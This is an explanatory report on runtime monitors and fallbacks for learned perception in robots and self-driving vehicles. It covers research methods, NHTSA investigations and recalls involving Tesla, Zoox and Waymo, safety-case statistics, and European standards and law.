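The robot in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) steered with a neural network in familiar surroundings and reverted to a cautious planner when its camera images looked unfamiliar. It detected unfamiliar images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. An autoencoder tends to do this poorly on images unlike its training data, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score.

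In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50% faster with the network than with the cautious planner. In new ones, it used the cautious planner while collecting images for further training.

With this design, a false alarm only slows the robot down. Suppose the cautious planner drives at 1 meter per second and the network at 1.5. If false alarms cover a fifth of a 100-meter route, the trip takes 73 seconds instead of 67. Engineers can therefore set a much lower alarm threshold than they could if every alarm stopped the robot.

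A simpler controller is also easier to check. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* explains that engineers can prove properties of controllers based on traditional planning algorithms, whereas the complexity that makes deep policies capable also makes them hard to analyze. But such a proof usually assumes that the controller's inputs are accurate. Suppose the delivery robot's alarm fires because its camera network labels the duckweed on a canal as "grass". A verified fallback that pulls over onto the nearest grass could drive the robot into the canal if it uses the same labels.

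### Keeping an escape route open

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that always has a fallback it can carry out without the perception system in doubt. The fallback relies on a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using only its remaining reliable sensors. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set because it no longer needs to see obstacles.

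At every step, the controller makes two plans: a task plan that uses the camera, and a backup plan that leads to the recovery set without the camera. The backup plan must work for every disturbance and perception error within stated limits. Both plans begin with the same action, so the controller never takes an action that has no backup plan. If the alarm fires after that action, the robot follows the rest of the backup plan, which the controller calculated while perception was still reliable.

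For example, before driving onto the tracks at a railway crossing, a delivery robot could check that its wheel sensors alone would be enough to guide it to the far side. If not, it would wait on the sidewalk.

Sinha and colleagues tested backup plans on a simulated drone that had to cross a road with safe landing areas on both sides. Their controller kept a landing on the near side possible, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a path to land on the far side. A second controller looked for a landing path only after its vision had failed, and crashed in the road. In another test, the drone's vision failed while it was landing. The drone with a backup plan flew up and away, while one whose controller assumed its vision always worked crashed into the ground. Both tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but don't test how well an alarm works.

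The aircraft test used a real score, an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position on the runway from camera images, but the simulator also included night, rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

The researchers chose the alarm threshold in a way that limits missed faults instead of false alarms. A fault meant an error of more than 1.3 meters in sideways position or 7 degrees in heading. They took the score at the first fault in each recorded run. If *n* of the recorded runs contain a fault, the chance of missing the next one is at most

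δ + 1/(n + 1)

where engineers choose δ. To guarantee a miss rate of 5%, they need at least 20 recorded faults, since with fewer the monitor would have to raise an alarm at every step. Recording them in a simulator is safe.

Acting on a score changes what the robot encounters. To deal with this, they recorded their runs with the same controller they would later deploy, and used the simulator's true positions as a perfect monitor. Recorded and deployed runs then have the same distribution up to the first fault, as long as the mix of weather stays the same.

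With 100 recorded runs and 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit as low as 5%. At a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. The researchers also simulated what would have happened without each emergency stop, and the aircraft would have failed in over 80% of cases. The other stops were unnecessary, and the system could not resume after stopping.

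### Asking a person

The robot can ask a person for help, because a person may understand a scene that the robot's networks misinterpret. But people take time to respond, so asking suits a robot that can wait safely, such as one that hasn't started moving, as in KnowNo. Most experiments on asking during a task come from imitation learning, in which a robot learns from a person's demonstrations and corrections.

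Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let a learning policy act only when two conditions held:

‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Here *ā* is the average action of an ensemble of policies, σ² is the variance among them, and *a*_expert is the expert's action. The variance matters because experts tend to avoid danger, so states unlike those in their demonstrations are more likely to be close to a failure, and the policy should have less freedom there. In simulation, combining the two conditions made training safer and produced a better policy. However, the first condition requires an expert's action for comparison, and *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on this method, notes that the expert provides one at every step. A robot working alone could use only the second condition.

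Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that familiar states can also be risky. Every demonstration of threading a ring onto a cylinder includes the moment when the two must line up, so that moment is familiar but still easy to get wrong. Their robot asks for help if the ensemble's variance is high or if a separate network estimates a low chance of success. The robot regains control only at a lower risk than the one that triggers a request, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

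The thresholds depend on how often the person is willing to help. If the person is willing to help 1% of the time, each threshold is the value that 1% of previously visited states exceed. This limits the person's workload under familiar conditions, but not the number of missed failures.

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the operator as

burden = C × (L + I)

where *C* is the number of interventions, *L* the time lost in switching attention, and *I* the number of actions the person takes per intervention. They had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, the participants instead watched the robots continuously and decided for themselves when to step in.

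| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Frequent brief requests for help can burden a person more than a few long ones. SafeDAgger required 31% more human actions than ThriftyDAgger. If each switch of control takes as much time as ten actions, SafeDAgger's total burden is 76% higher, equivalent to about 455 actions compared with 258.

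The operators' workload grows with the size of the fleet. If 50 delivery robots each raise one alarm an hour and each alarm takes two minutes to resolve, the alarms create 100 minutes of work every hour, too much for one operator. Robots would wait longer and longer for help, and each would need a safe place to wait.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) later questioned whether an ensemble's variance is a good reason to ask for help. Their paper, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, gives two examples from a driving simulator. When the car in front turned suddenly, a person would have taken over, but the variance stayed below the threshold. On a curve that the policy could already handle, the variance rose above the threshold. They instead trained a network to predict when a person would intervene, and report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in human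 effort and learning efficiency.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use Robometer, the vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The robot asks for help if estimated progress falls steadily over 75 steps, as when the robot drops an object, or shows no upward trend over 225 steps, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp. They chose these settings in simulation and used them unchanged on a real Franka arm.

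To score the robot's requests for help, they divide its success rate with help available by 1 plus the share of runs in which it asks. A robot that never asks therefore scores its own success rate, and one that always asks scores 0.50 if the person always succeeds. The table adds these two rules, "never ask" and "always ask", to the published results for the arm's original policy, with 20 runs per entry.

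| Task | Never ask | Always ask | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.588 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.548 |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.594 | 0.559 | 0.500 |
| Empty a basket | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Reward-DAgger beat the better simple rule on three tasks, each by less than 0.10. On the basket-emptying task, never asking for help would have scored much higher than any of the three methods. The score gives no extra weight to failures that cause damage, so an operator handling fragile objects might still prefer a robot that asks. Li and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often asked for help during runs that were going well.

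They describe their method as reactive, because the robot asks only after something has started to go wrong. A robot that keeps missing a grasp may continue for several seconds before it asks, which they say limits the method's use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is the simplest fallback for a slow wheeled robot on a sidewalk, but it is dangerous or impossible for many other robots. A drone falls if it cuts its motors, and it may drift while landing if it no longer knows its position. Sinha and colleagues assumed a drift of up to about 0.33 meters per second in wind, so a 15-second descent could end about 5 meters from the intended spot, possibly in a road.

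A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, so it has to finish the step and plant its feet. It may be able to do this on flat ground with only joint and balance sensors, but not on stairs it can no longer see.

Stopping can be dangerous. A car that brakes safely can still be a hazard if it halts in a traffic lane. A robot arm may drop what it is holding if it cuts power to its gripper, or leave a hot pan above someone's hand if it stops with the power on. If the way back is still clear, the arm could retrace its recorded movements without using the camera and return the load to where it picked it up.

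Engineers therefore need to define a recovery set for each robot and task, and check how long the robot takes to reach it. If a drone needs 15 seconds to land, an alarm two seconds before its battery fails is of little use.

### Did the response prevent failures?

An alarm may come too late for the fallback to prevent a failure, and the fallback can itself cause an accident. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would fail without a monitor. The monitor flags 40 of them, but only 25 early enough for the fallback to work. It also raises 100 false alarms, and the fallback causes an accident in two of them. The true-positive rate is 80%, but the number of failures, including those two accidents, falls only from 50 to 27.

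Most of the monitor tests described earlier would report only the 80%. In an earlier overview, Sinha and colleagues similarly criticized OOD benchmarks, saying it is often unclear how a method tested on them would affect a deployed robot.

In Hoque and colleagues' tests on the simulated ring task, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 runs alone and in all 20 runs when it could ask for help. One alternative version asked only because of unfamiliarity, and another only because of risk. Each succeeded in 49 of 100 runs alone. With help, the unfamiliarity version succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and the risk version in 12 of 20, so unfamiliarity was the more useful reason to ask.

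They also had a real surgical robot thread a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 runs on its own and in all 15 when it could ask for help, which it did 0.4 times per run on average. This is direct evidence that asking for help can prevent failures in a physical task, but only three more runs succeeded, and the robot could safely wait for an answer.

Li and colleagues' results on the Franka arm are less direct. A run counted as a success if the robot completed the task alone, or if it asked for help while a person judged the situation still recoverable. The scores therefore only estimate how many failures a person could have prevented.

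## What has happened where such signals guarded vehicles on public roads?

In the cases US regulators have documented, warnings often came too late or not at all, and one vehicle that did detect a hazard responded too weakly. The largest investigation covers about 3.2 million Teslas and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Needless braking has also led to injuries. Regulators mostly hear about crashes and complaints, so nobody outside the companies can tell how often such signals have prevented harm.

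### Tesla's check for impaired cameras

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It drives the car, but a person must supervise it and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The warning helps only if it leaves the driver enough time to react.

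In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and it upgraded the investigation to a more detailed stage covering 3,203,754 vehicles.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

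When the driver most needed a warning, the monitor gave it late or not at all. The same glare may have disturbed both the detector and the monitor, as heavy noise did in the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, but NHTSA has not published enough about Tesla's monitor to tell.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report on the crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Tesla already knew about the fatal crash when it started work on the update, so that crash is not an independent test. NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated version. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to analyze six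 more recent incidents.

The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that it had not been able to identify such crashes consistently because of limitations in its data and labeling, and NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported them in some periods as a result.

### Why NHTSA wants every delay measured

A warning that comes just before impact could be late for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. So NHTSA asks for each delay separately in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2. The right-hand column gives a likely explanation for a bad value.

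| Delay | What a bad value would suggest |
|---|---|
| From the obscured view to the system recognizing it | The monitor is slow or insensitive |
| From recognition to the driver alert | The alert's threshold is too high, or it waits too long for confirmation |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | The system keeps driving too long in conditions it can't handle |
| From the alert to disengagement | The driver gets too little time to take over |

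Suppose a car traveling at 30 meters per second is 150 meters from a stopped truck when glare hides the truck from its cameras. The monitor takes 2 seconds to detect the glare and another second to alert the driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to react. By then the car has covered 135 meters. Braking at 6 meters per second squared, it needs 75 meters to stop but has only 15, so it hits the truck at about 27 meters per second. If the monitor had detected the glare and alerted the driver within half a second, the driver would have started braking with 90 meters left and stopped in time.

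The letter also asks what the car itself does at or before disengagement, such as slowing down.

Drivers also have to notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied how they affect drivers' ability to respond. The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

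Tesla has been more confident in public. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA asks Tesla for the tests behind this claim and for an explanation of 15 public statements. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website does say, in smaller print, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

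NHTSA also asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. As of early December, the answers were not public, NHTSA had not announced a recall over the monitor, and the investigation appeared to still be open.

### Robotaxis in smoke, floods and construction zones

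A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its software has to choose a safe response, sometimes with help from remote staff. Three recalls in 2026 involved conditions that the vehicles did not recognize or did not handle properly. The companies' filings do not mention an OOD or uncertainty score, so these cases are evidence about recognizing and responding to unusual conditions in general.

The first involved Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit. On June 20, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which Quartz (2026) places in Las Vegas. Nobody had marked off the scene with cones. According to Zoox's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the robotaxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it backed out, and first responders then put out cones. Nobody was hurt.

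Some part of the software evidently reacted, but only after the robotaxi had entered the scene. Stopping there also carried a risk, because a stationary vehicle can block emergency crews. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top US auto safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

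Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles. It first strengthened its measures for keeping them away from active fires, then on July 15 released software that improves how they detect and respond to heavy smoke. It said its review found no other event of this kind.

In the second case, the vehicle detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a better detector would not have fixed the problem. On April 20, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, stopped them from operating at times and places when flooding was more likely on faster roads.

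The third case involved closed freeways. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in which its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the vehicles' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo, the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

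Errors cluster in a fleet because vehicles that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure. Seven vehicles entering in one day are therefore much weaker evidence of seven separate problems than seven unrelated drivers would be. For the same reason, if one vehicle's monitor misses a closure, the next vehicle's probably will too.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the vehicle when it detects that the vehicle *may* be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, and all the affected vehicles had the update by June 29.

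A single uncertainty threshold that always triggers the same response could not handle both construction zones and flooded roads. Slowing down when uncertain was part of the remedy for construction zones, where it gives the vehicle more time to spot workers and barriers. In the flood, slowing down was the defect, because a vehicle that enters deep water slowly can still lose control and so has to stop before reaching it.

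In all three cases, the company first restricted where or when its vehicles drove. Such restrictions don't depend on the vehicle detecting anything unusual, but they work only for hazards the company can anticipate, such as a forecast storm or a planned closure.

Overconfidence was the problem in an earlier Zoox recall. On April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car, causing minor damage and no injuries. The Verge Today reports that Zoox updated 270 vehicles to correct an "inaccurately confident prediction". The problem could arise at more than 40 miles per hour, when another vehicle approached the robotaxi's lane from a driveway and then stopped. Suppose the software assigns a 99% probability to such a vehicle continuing to move, when 70% would be justified. The robotaxi would then be less likely to slow down in case the vehicle stops.

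### Braking for nothing

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, which it closed on June 29, 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents, or about one for every 27 cars, but no crashes or injuries. NHTSA's sources included 1,182 consumer complaints.

Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that unexpected braking by Zoox vehicles led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. Zoox identified two situations that its software had handled badly. In one, the vehicle could brake unnecessarily hard when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

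Zoox told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither issue was a defect, because the situations were rare and the severity low. It nevertheless decided on a recall in March 2025, "in light of NHTSA's position". It had already updated the software.

In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about every FSD update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false braking or slowdowns in poor visibility, and about any trade-offs, including changes in the rate of missed detections. If Tesla reduced false braking by raising a threshold, the same change could have made the system slower to react to real fog. NHTSA has not concluded that this happened and is asking for the counts first.

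### Two cars standing still

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the danger of stopping on a freeway, although nobody has publicly established why either car stopped. On October 6, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was standing in the center lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. when a truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, killing the 43-year-old driver. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

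Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The report lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 miles per hour. In *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (2026), Lambert found the same entries for an October 31 crash in Mesa, Arizona, in which a pickup truck hit a stationary 2020 Model 3 from behind just after 3 a.m. and the Tesla's driver died.

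The visible entries on the Florida stop don't show whether the system, the driver or a mechanical fault stopped the car, or whether any monitor raised an alarm. Lambert writes that Tesla's data can explain the stop because the system was engaged. Popa (2026) points out in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted three entries in both reports: the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

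The crashes are therefore not evidence that a false alarm killed anyone.

### What remains private

None of these documents shows which scores the companies compute. In its letter, NHTSA names two Tesla components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training and test data contained. It also asks for their classification thresholds and their counts of true and false positives. These questions suggest that the components are trained classifiers with a cutoff. Unlike an OOD score, which rises for anything unfamiliar, such classifiers may miss conditions that nobody labeled. Zoox and Waymo disclose even less, and the field for the cause is blank in all three of their 2026 filings.

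The companies also don't disclose how they set their thresholds. Outsiders can't check whether Tesla chose its threshold to limit missed warnings, to limit false alarms or simply because it worked well in testing, or whether the test data resembled the roads where the crashes happened.

No one can calculate from these documents how often an alarm prevented harm. If one monitor gave 10,000 timely warnings in fog and another gave ten, but each missed nine crashes, the crash reports would look the same for both. Estimating the benefit would require the number of alarms, how many were correct, what happened after each, and how far the cars drove in similar conditions without an alarm. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help with crash rates, but it has not asked for that mileage to be broken down by visibility.

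Some of this may stay private even after regulators have seen it. The Dutch regulator approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 and, according to Popa, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. NHTSA's letter also allows Tesla to request confidential treatment for its answers, including the thresholds.

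## What must be shown before a monitor is trusted with a physical action?

Developers need to show how often a monitor misses a particular hazard when the model it checks is already wrong, and to show that the fallback works once the alarm fires. No major standard or EU law sets a maximum for that miss rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent hazardous events with no misses. The robot studies described so far mostly included between ten and a few hundred failures, and monitors missed many of them.

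### The monitor's place in a safety case

Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence combined with a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system, work out how each learned component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for each component.

Suppose the delivery robot's operator will accept one drive into water per million trips. One trip in a thousand passes close to open water, and the camera network mislabels the water on 5% of those trips. If the robot drove in after every such error, it would have 50 accidents per million trips. The monitor and the fallback together must prevent 49 of the 50, so they may fail in at most 2% of the cases where the network is wrong. Late alarms and failed stops count toward that 2%.

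The safety case must also cover what happens when the monitor fails. A false alarm might stop the robot on a railway crossing. A crashed monitor raises no alarm, so engineers might make the robot slow down whenever a new score doesn't arrive on time.

Hodge and colleagues want requirements for OOD detectors to be measurable, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, because asking for "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no specific target. They also warn that such figures don't prove safety, since a system that performs correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. They consider approximate methods such as ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout good enough for testing a model before release and for less critical systems, but not for most safety-critical monitoring during operation.

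Some hazards are easy to turn into something a monitor can measure. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The same rule would make a car stop for every object the laser detects, and raw camera pixels don't show where the pedestrians are, so the car's monitor has to watch the network that finds pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues suggest concentrating on the speeds and distances at which a mistake by that network would be dangerous.

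OOD detection is also useful when the robot makes no errors, because it can show that the robot has left the operating conditions its safety case assumes. The robot may still drive safely outside those conditions, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that it will. Hodge and colleagues therefore want systems to log such departures during operation. If the delivery robot's monitor flags an unfamiliar surface on every tenth trip, the engineers should question whether their training data cover the city, even if nothing has gone wrong.

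### Why it takes 300 events

If a monitor misses a share *p* of hazardous events, the chance that it catches *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1% requires 299 events with no misses, about 475 with one miss, or about 630 with two.

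Few robot studies come close to this standard. Sentinel caught all ten failures of the chair-pushing robot, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. For so few failures, the exact bound is a little lower than 3/n. Liu and colleagues tested monitors on sets of 60 and 75 simulated failures, where catching every failure would only have shown a miss rate below about 5% and 4%, respectively. Bhardwaj and colleagues had 300 simulated failures, which would have been enough, but the best monitor in their timing comparison missed 23% of them.

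Conformal prediction seems to need less data. With the method Sinha and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft, about 100 recorded faults are enough to set a threshold with a 1% miss rate. But that 1% is an average, so the threshold the engineers get could be worse, whereas the 300 events give 95% confidence in one particular monitor.

The delivery robot's safety case requires the monitor to have a miss rate of at most 2%, and showing this takes about 150 events without a miss. Only encounters in which the network mislabels the water count, because that is when the robot depends on the monitor. The network mislabels water in 5% of encounters, so collecting 150 of these events takes about 3,000 encounters, or three million ordinary trips.

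Engineers would have to stage or simulate most of these events, and the count is valid only if the events are independent and resemble what the robot will meet. For example, 150 images of one canal are closer to one event than to 150. If none of the tests includes duckweed, the monitor could miss every duckweed-covered canal and still pass. Replaying recorded images can also make a system look safer than it is. Ferreira and colleagues describe an earlier study in which simulations of the whole system revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

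Strictly, the count of test events starts again whenever engineers retrain the network or move the threshold, because the old events tested a different system. Engineers may be able to rerun recorded and simulated events with little effort, but not staged events that depend on how the robot reacts.

### When the model and its monitor fail together

The chance that the network and the monitor both fail equals the product of their failure rates only if they fail independently. In that case, if the network mislabels 5% of open water and the monitor misses 10%, both should fail in 0.5% of encounters. The calculation doesn't hold when one condition disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

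Suppose low sun shines into the robot's camera in 400 of 10,000 encounters with water. In those encounters, the sun makes the network wrong 80% of the time and stops the monitor from raising an alarm 90% of the time. In other light, the network and the monitor fail rarely and independently.

| Light | Encounters | Network wrong | Monitor silent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 400 | 320 | 360 | 288 |
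| Other | 9,600 | 180 | 640 | 12 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |

The overall rates are still 5% and 10%, but the network and the monitor both fail in 300 encounters, six times the 50 expected from multiplying the rates. The monitor misses 60% of the network's errors, far above the safety case's 2% limit. An engineer who tested the monitor on all open water, including water that the network labeled correctly, would report a miss rate of 10%.

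How much a monitor shares with its model depends on the monitor's design. Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which are part of the model they monitor, from "wrappers", which are separate algorithms around it. A filter needs less computation, but its performance depends on the model's. For example, an energy score is computed from the same logits as the predicted label, so the same fault can distort both. A wrapper can have its own network and training data, but if it uses the same camera as the model, low sun affects both.

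In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, heavy image noise disabled the monitor that read the detector's outputs but not the check on the raw image. Glare may have disabled Tesla's monitor in the same way.

Shared hardware can also cause the monitor and the model to fail together. A monitor that runs on the same processor as the model can stall along with it, and one power failure can stop both.

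### Independent sensors and simple rules

A sensor that works differently from the camera can break the link. Ferreira and colleagues describe one system that checks a camera network's labels against the shapes in a lidar scan, and another that uses a second camera to find objects the first one missed. These checks work for geometric tasks, such as finding an obstacle, but are little help when the task is only to identify what something is.

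Suppose the delivery robot also has a downward-facing laser that detects drops ahead, and that it misses open water in 3% of encounters, whatever the light. The laser would miss nine of the 300 encounters in which both the network and the monitor fail. That is 1.8% of the network's 500 errors, just within the limit if the robot always stops in time.

This calculation also multiplies rates, so it needs the same scrutiny. Low sun may not affect the laser, but a canal whose surface is level with the path has no drop for the laser to detect, and a mat of duckweed may reflect the laser much as turf does. Both sensors could then miss the same canal, the camera because the surface is green and the laser because it is flat. Engineers need to test all the safeguards on the same events and count how often they fail together.

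Rules that don't involve learning can also help. One rule could keep the robot on the sidewalk marked on its map, whatever the camera shows. That rule fails when the map is out of date or the robot misjudges its position, but those problems have little to do with the sun. Other rules check a network's outputs for consistency. One monitor that Ferreira and colleagues describe raises an alarm if a detected object keeps appearing and disappearing between video frames.

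Simple rules are easier to inspect than a neural network, but experts have to design them for each application. Ferreira and colleagues also note that monitors built on such specialized knowledge seem to raise more false alarms. False alarms increase further with each added check that can stop the robot on its own. If three independent checks of this kind each raise a false alarm on 5% of trips, 14% of trips have at least one. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to under 1%, but then the laser can't stop the robot when the sun has disabled the other two.

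### What standards and laws require

None of the main documents sets a maximum miss rate for a monitor of this kind.

| Document | Force in December 2026 | Most relevant demand |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Voluntary | Reduce hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera blinded by glare |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Voluntary | Support the safety of AI components with arguments and evidence |
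| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Voluntary | Provide a safety case for the whole product |
| EU aviation regulator's AI guidance | Not binding | Define the operating conditions of each learned component |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, due to apply from January 2027 | Stop moving parts if a protective device fails |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for products | Law, applying from August 2028 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness |

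Voluntary standards can become binding if a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. ISO 21448 leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety performance. A company could follow either standard and still have to justify the figure it chose.

In aviation, specifications for trustworthy AI are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance on machine learning, including a separate chapter on reducing the safety risks of AI. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 would add detailed specifications based on the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists monitoring during operation among the practical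 considerations.

For robots that count as machinery, the most concrete rule is in the Machinery Regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex, 2026). If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the machine must not start or its moving parts must stop. A monitor can meet this requirement for a cut cable or a crashed program. But a learned monitor can also fail by giving a low score to a hazard such as a canal while every component works normally, so nothing triggers the stop.

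The regulation also treats emergency stop devices as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A manufacturer therefore can't use an emergency stop to justify a weak monitor.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under it, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonized standards on AI yet, although its basic safety requirements still apply.

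Whether a monitor falls under these requirements depends partly on what it is used for. The amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An OOD score that stops a robot arm near a worker would qualify, but one used only to pick out badly made parts would not, unless its failure could hurt someone. The high-risk rules cover a safety component only if the product also needs an independent safety assessment.

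*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) criticizes the change. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The paper argues that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The requirements that the Commission must carry over include automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. These could help supply the missing record, but they need not apply until August 2028.
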